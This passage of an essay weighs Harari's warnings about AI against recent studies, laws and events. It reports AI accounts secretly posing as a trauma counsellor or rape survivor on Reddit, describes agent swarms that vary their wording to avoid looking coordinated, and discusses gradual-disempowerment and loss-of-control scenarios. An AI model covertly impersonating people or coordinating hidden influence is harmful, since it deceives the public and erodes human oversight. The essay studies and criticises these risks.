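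Researchers at the University of Zurich came close to an answer with an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling anyone. Some were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

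The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI comment. The generic version used only the post itself. The personalized version also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their Reddit history. The fine-tuned version came from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft paper, reports that the personalized comments won deltas about 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the fine-tuned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. The team also reported that no user said they suspected its accounts were AI.

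The comparison with humans is the weakest part, because the researchers did not randomly assign human comments and many Reddit users write quick, low-effort replies. The forum is also unusually favourable, since its members have asked to hear the other side. Still, this partly answers MarkW, because a bot can go where people are already looking for an argument. Personal tailoring added about one point, so the results give much less support to fears about it.

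The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained that it broke the forum's rules on undisclosed AI. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. This was a kind of self-correction, but it came only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators knew about the experiment because the researchers had told them.

The Zurich accounts each tried to win an argument. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., 2026) focuses on accounts that work together. It describes groups of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, join a community, vary their wording to avoid looking coordinated, and adjust to how people respond. Such a group could make a fringe view seem popular without winning any arguments. This is a more sophisticated version of Harari's example of the 500 shares, and it makes his case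 better than the usual talk of a flood of text. But the article warns about what the technology makes possible and does not measure how often it happens.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to Harari's ban. Companies that supply AI systems meant to interact with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose it. The text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching them.

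The gaps affect Harari's own examples. A simple program that only shares other people's posts doesn't generate content or converse with anyone, so Article 50 probably doesn't apply to it. A newspaper that edited an article by one of the invented journalists and took responsibility for it could probably rely on the exception for human review.

Since July 2019, a California law has forbidden using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. The law doesn't cover a bot that argues about immigration without trying to sell anything or influence a vote. Since January 2026, another California law has required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are AI if a reasonable user would otherwise be misled.

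The United States has no federal law on AI in elections, as Bode and Groome note. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* counts 28 states with laws on AI in political ads, most of which require disclosure rather than ban the ads. In an early test of these laws, Oregon officials are investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary, failed to disclose AI in a series of campaign videos (OPB, 2026). Stricter laws have raised the free speech problem that Harari dismissed. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it probably violated the First Amendment.

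All these rules work best against people who can be found and fined. Foreign operatives will not label their own bots, and software may not be able to identify them either. When Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had made the material themselves.

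### Whether labels change minds

Even if every bot carried a label, its messages might be about as persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much they changed their minds.

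Labels do seem to affect whether people believe a bare claim. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi found that the label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less willing to share them. The effect was small and applied to both true and false headlines. The difference may be that readers can judge an argument on its merits, whereas a headline gives them little to judge except its source.

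Harari's remedy would therefore probably do little to stop AI from persuading people, since a reader may find an argument equally convincing from a person or a machine. It has a better chance of stopping bots from making an opinion look more popular than it is, because 500 labelled bots would no longer look like 500 citizens. Neither experiment tested this. The Zurich study also had no group of accounts that admitted to being AI, so it cannot show how much pretending to be human contributed to its results.

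The ban would also not cover AI systems that disclose that they are AI. These systems are often useful. Bode and Groome describe an audit in which most chatbots and AI search summaries correctly answered about 92% to 95% of questions about how, when and where to vote, though they did worse in Spanish. They also cite a survey in which 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a video, linked to Russia and probably made with AI, that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct the day after early voting began in Texas. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims to people who knew they were using AI.

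## A culture written by machines

The last of Harari's three warnings is about a world where machines make most of the stories, songs and images that shape people's minds. Labelling every AI system would do little about this. The warning came up two hours into the episode, when Fridman asked about Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who fears that AI might kill everyone. Harari said he shared that worry but worried more about people slowly losing control "of our lives and of the future."

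### Decisions and ideas

Harari based his fear on the claims that AI is the first tool to make decisions and the first to create new ideas. He concluded from these claims that AI is also the first technology to take power away from people instead of giving it to them.

The claim about ideas has become very hard to doubt since 2023. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture with a single case, make up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human ones. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*,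 found a similar share, 78 of 372, in a batch of results OpenAI released in October.

AI's ideas are less alien than Harari's vocabulary suggests. Much human creativity consists of seeing where an old trick fits, and AI can do this too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that he found his favourite trick, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative.

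"Entirely by itself" is an exaggeration, since people at OpenAI decided to pose about 4,000 problems to its model. Harari's conclusion about power also doesn't follow from his two claims. For example, Alpöge can prove more with Claude than without it. When a model makes a bank's mortgage decision, the loan officer loses power, but the applicant doesn't, because the applicant never made that decision. Handing over decisions takes power from people as a whole only if those who handed them over can't take them back.

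Personal agents are a good example of this. OpenAI made its agents, called Dots, available to subscribers on its ordinary paid plan on 2 December 2026. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot looks for ways to help before the user asks. It may notice that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper and check the shop's price-match policy, but it starts a refund request only once the user approves. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that American subscribers can also approve a Dot's purchases. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes a test by the journalist Casey Newton, whose Dot declined a radio request that clashed with his schedule.

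An approval button leaves the final decision with the user, but by then the agent has already decided which offers to look at and which to drop, and the user can't approve an offer they never see. This is a mild, everyday version of what Harari fears, in which people stay in charge with less knowledge of what they oversee.

### The world of illusions

Fridman asked whether the danger of machine-made ideas was that human thinking would go stale. Harari said the danger was instead that "we can't resist the ideas," because people need some vision of the creative process behind an idea to resist it.

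Harari compared a culture written by machines to three old philosophical puzzles. Plato imagined prisoners chained in a cave who take shadows on the wall for reality. Descartes asked how he could know that a demon was not surrounding him with illusions. The Buddha asked whether people's desires, and even their understanding of themselves, come from illusions they have always lived in. Harari said these questions are becoming practical engineering problems. Until now, humans have made all the stories, paintings and operas that shaped human minds. If most of them come from an intelligence "that we don't understand, but it understands us", he said, people will live in a kind of spiritual enslavement.

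The argument about the creative process is too broad, because people can judge and resist an idea without knowing how anyone arrived at it. Nobody knows exactly who wrote the Book of Genesis or how, and plenty of people resist it. Leech and colleagues note that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nothing like Lean exists for a story about a nation or a god. Readers can check its facts, but not whether the nation deserves their loyalty. The mathematical results therefore confirm Harari's claim about new ideas, but in the field where new ideas are easiest to resist.

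Harari also contradicted himself. Two minutes after saying that AI would enslave people because it understands them, he said that giving it control of ideas would be very dangerous "because it doesn't understand us." He may have meant two kinds of understanding. A slot machine designer, for example, can know what keeps people playing without knowing what would make their lives go well.

His proposed remedy addresses the second kind. Harari, who meditates for two hours a day, told Fridman that for every dollar and minute people spend on developing AI, they should spend another on developing human consciousness, and then "the human mind will be okay". Whether humanity already meets this target depends on what counts as developing consciousness. The largest technology companies spent several hundred billion dollars in 2025, mostly on data centres, while the world spends several trillion a year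 on education, so if schools count, the target is already met many times over. If only research on consciousness and training in introspection count, spending is far below it, and it's unclear who would pay or how the field could use so much money. A better understanding of psychology would also help anyone who wants to build a more manipulative machine. The proposal makes most sense as a complaint about priorities.

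### From *Nexus* to Davos

In *Nexus*, Harari extended his theory of shared stories to machines. People create money and nations by exchanging stories, and computers can similarly create new realities by exchanging data. These realities exist only between computers but still affect people. A website's Google rank is an early example, because it has no physical form but businesses depend on it.

Since then he has returned most often to finance. At Davos in January 2026, he asked how anyone could train economists once AI systems had built a financial system too complex for a human brain, according to the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He developed the example in an August interview with The Economist, which ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026) carries in Russian. He said that shares control cows' lives although cows don't understand them, and that people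 could end up in the same position. His interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, objected that people would lose trust in such a system, as they did in 2008. Harari answered that trust would move from humans to algorithms, and said it already has with cryptocurrency, which he called money created by AI. That is wrong about Bitcoin, whose rules people wrote and anyone can read. His better example is that people who say they distrust editors still let an algorithm choose their news.

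Harari also predicted in the Davos speech that AI will take over everything made of words. Soon, he said, "most of the words in our minds will originate in a machine", according to the transcript in dig.watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). The moderator, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, doubted that people would value machine-written books as much. Nobody would admire a robot for outrunning Usain Bolt, she said, because people value the struggle behind a human achievement. Harari replied that nobody built human identity on running, and asked whether she would follow a human financial adviser with a moving life story or an AI with better advice. His argument is more convincing for financial advice, where the client can measure the result, than for a novel or a eulogy, where people may care who is speaking.

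Before taking Tracey's questions, Harari had ended his speech by asking the leaders in the room whether their countries would recognize AI systems as legal persons, able to own property, sue and speak freely. The law already treats companies as persons, and New Zealand and India have extended that status to rivers and gods. Harari said humans make the decisions for all of these, but an AI could soon run a company with no executives or shareholders. He imagined the United States granting personhood to millions of AI systems and other countries having to decide whether to let them in.

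The American states of Idaho and Utah passed laws against legal personhood for AI in 2022 and 2024. These laws may matter less than they seem to, because an AI can run a company without legal personhood if a human signs whatever it proposes. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American company law might even let software control a company that has no human members. Harari's argument has also changed since 2023, when he expected courts to treat AI as conscious because people would grow attached to it. In Davos he said that AI systems have neither body nor mind but can still function as persons.

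By October he sounded more urgent. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he told the journalist Maria Ressa that "we are still in control", but that wrong decisions could end this within a very short time. He wanted companies to use existing AI in medicine and transport and to stop racing towards superintelligence. He said that no less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. His own account of prehistory weakens this argument, because it says modern humans beat the bigger-brained Neanderthals by cooperating better. Politicians also controlled the physicists who built the atom bomb. Harari could answer that the gap between people and AI will be far wider than that between a president and a physicist, but that argument relies on the size of the gap rather than historical precedent.

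### How much of the culture machines already write

Machines write a large share of new text, though much less of what people read. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector over 65,000 English-language articles from a public archive of the web. By late 2024, about half of new articles appeared to be AI-written, and the share then levelled off. But Graphite found that humans had written about 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search. Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI had helped write up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024. These figures are old by the standards of the field, and detectors are less reliable on text that a person has edited.

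Speech has changed a little too. Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied hundreds of thousands of recorded academic talks and podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, speakers began to use words it uses disproportionately, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often than earlier trends would predict. Some may have been reading AI-written scripts, though this is less likely in casual podcasts. The study is evidence that people adopt language from machines, but they can do so without adopting beliefs.

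The influence will also probably run in a different direction from the one Harari expects. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) suggests that language models could conserve today's norms and biases, because they learn from existing text, reproduce it around the world, and so shape the data for later models. This is close to the staleness Fridman asked about, which Harari partly conceded when he said that AI was mostly digesting the products of human culture.

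*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) extends the idea by drawing on research into model collapse, in which models that train on other models' output gradually lose rare and varied material. Developers can protect a model by keeping text from before the AI boom. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), this can keep the data clean but cannot restore the independence of the people who produce new data, because AI has already influenced them. The article calls the long-run consequences "genuinely unknown", which seems right. A culture that repeats itself would be a loss, but a different one from being enslaved by an alien culture.

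### Holy books for new cults

In a 2023 Economist essay, Harari predicted cults with scriptures written by a machine. At Davos, he imagined an AI religion with millions of believers. Later that month, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents had created a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, with scriptures and prophets.

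This is a weaker test of the prediction than it sounds. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that nothing prevented a person from posting as one. Owners could also tell their agents what to write. Harari's theory depends on people believing a story and acting on it, for example by building a cathedral, and there was little sign that any humans believed the scriptures.

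Some chatbot users came closer to such a culture in 2025. The writer Adele Lopez described on LessWrong, an online forum, how people in long conversations with chatbots, especially OpenAI's GPT-4o, came to believe that they had awakened a conscious being. They posted its manifestos, which were full of spirals and recursion, and shared prompts to awaken the same persona in other chatbots. Journalists called the movement Spiralism. Its followers did believe machine-written texts and spread them, but they were a loose scattering of online groups, and the movement seems to have grown more out of private relationships with chatbots than out of the texts. It is therefore better evidence for Harari's warning about intimacy than for a culture nobody can see beyond.

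### Žižek's objection

The philosopher Slavoj Žižek accepts much of Harari's picture but questions its terms. In *HARARI'S 2030s* (Žižek, 2026), he asks whether language that acts on its own, with no subject behind it, still functions as language, and whether AI decides as humans do. Following Freud, he locates human freedom in the death drive, a capacity to choose nothing at all, and leaves open how far AI has anything like it.

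Neither question much weakens Harari's warning, which doesn't depend on machines having an inner life. A model can refuse someone a mortgage whether or not it has a death drive. The question about language is the better one, and the answer probably depends on what people use the words for. Machine-written myths could work, since a myth needs readers more than it needs an author. But a promise or a contract needs someone who can be held to it, so the dispute over legal personhood has practical consequences there.

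In the Spanish version of the essay, *La década de 2030 según Harari* (Žižek, 2026), Žižek adds that consciously planned technological manipulation increasingly creates people's picture of reality. This implies that someone is doing the planning, but Harari had given Fridman reasons to doubt that anyone could plan on such a scale.

### Does anyone have to be in control?

Discussing conspiracy theories, Harari argued that no small group can control a world this complex, and that the real dangers come from diffuse forces "not under the control of any single individual." He had also said that which story wins is largely a matter of chance. If nobody can steer the world or pick the winning story, it's hard to see how AI could hold everyone inside an illusion.

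Harari's three comparisons differ on whether someone is behind the illusion. Descartes's demon deceives on purpose, and in Plato's cave people carry the objects that cast the shadows. The Buddhist illusion has no author and comes from people's own ignorance and craving. Harari's examples at Davos differ in the same way. He told the story of the British king Vortigern, who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies and lost his country to them, as they wanted it for themselves. The incomprehensible financial system has no desires, and people can lose control of it without anyone running it.

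The version without a controller fits better with Harari's other views. Chance may still decide which story wins, but if machines write nearly all the stories, the winning one will probably be machine-written. A machine also doesn't need a theory of why stories spread if it can try out a million and repeat the ones that do.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues worked out a mechanism of this kind in 2025 and called it gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that hold back lose to their competitors, so nobody has to want the overall result. Their account of culture also explains why stories used to stay within limits, which Harari's does not. As *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* summarizes it, cultures had to keep people alive and economically productive, and this constraint disappears once AI makes human labour obsolete.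 Harari told Fridman that stories often spread by making people willing to die for them, but until now a story that killed all its believers would have disappeared too.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) says the process begins with culture. People draw on culture for the values they use to govern the economy and the state, so a distorted culture leads to bad politics, then weak regulation, then faster adoption of AI, which distorts the culture further. The paper says this is already happening and that social media algorithms have shifted election results, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014, too early to document most of it.

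*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that even the scenarios without a power-seeking AI depend on misaligned AI, meaning systems that don't do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. They have a point, because systems that each do what they are told can together produce a result nobody wants, as cars do in a traffic jam. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Progress in 2026 was largely consistent with that assumption, but it is still unproven for the decades ahead.

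The incentives also raise the question of who gains in the meantime. On 18 November 2026, The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* presented a dialogue between Harari and Suleyman on whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to understand. Microsoft, Suleyman's employer, publishes the Review. Kalaycı's *Harari ve Suleyman’ın Yapay Zekâ Beklentisi* (2026), a Marxist critique from Turkey, accuses the two of sharing an ideology, one speaking for bourgeois history and the other for monopoly capital. That is unfair to Harari, who said at Davos that AI "immigrants" would be loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean. But when he says that AI takes power from "us", he tends to skip the period in which it gives power to the companies that own it.

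Harari told Ressa that "we are still in control". By his own account nobody has ever been in charge, so the remark makes more sense if it means that people can still notice a mistake and undo it, as Americans did when they amended their constitution to abolish slavery. People could lose that ability without any person or machine gaining it.
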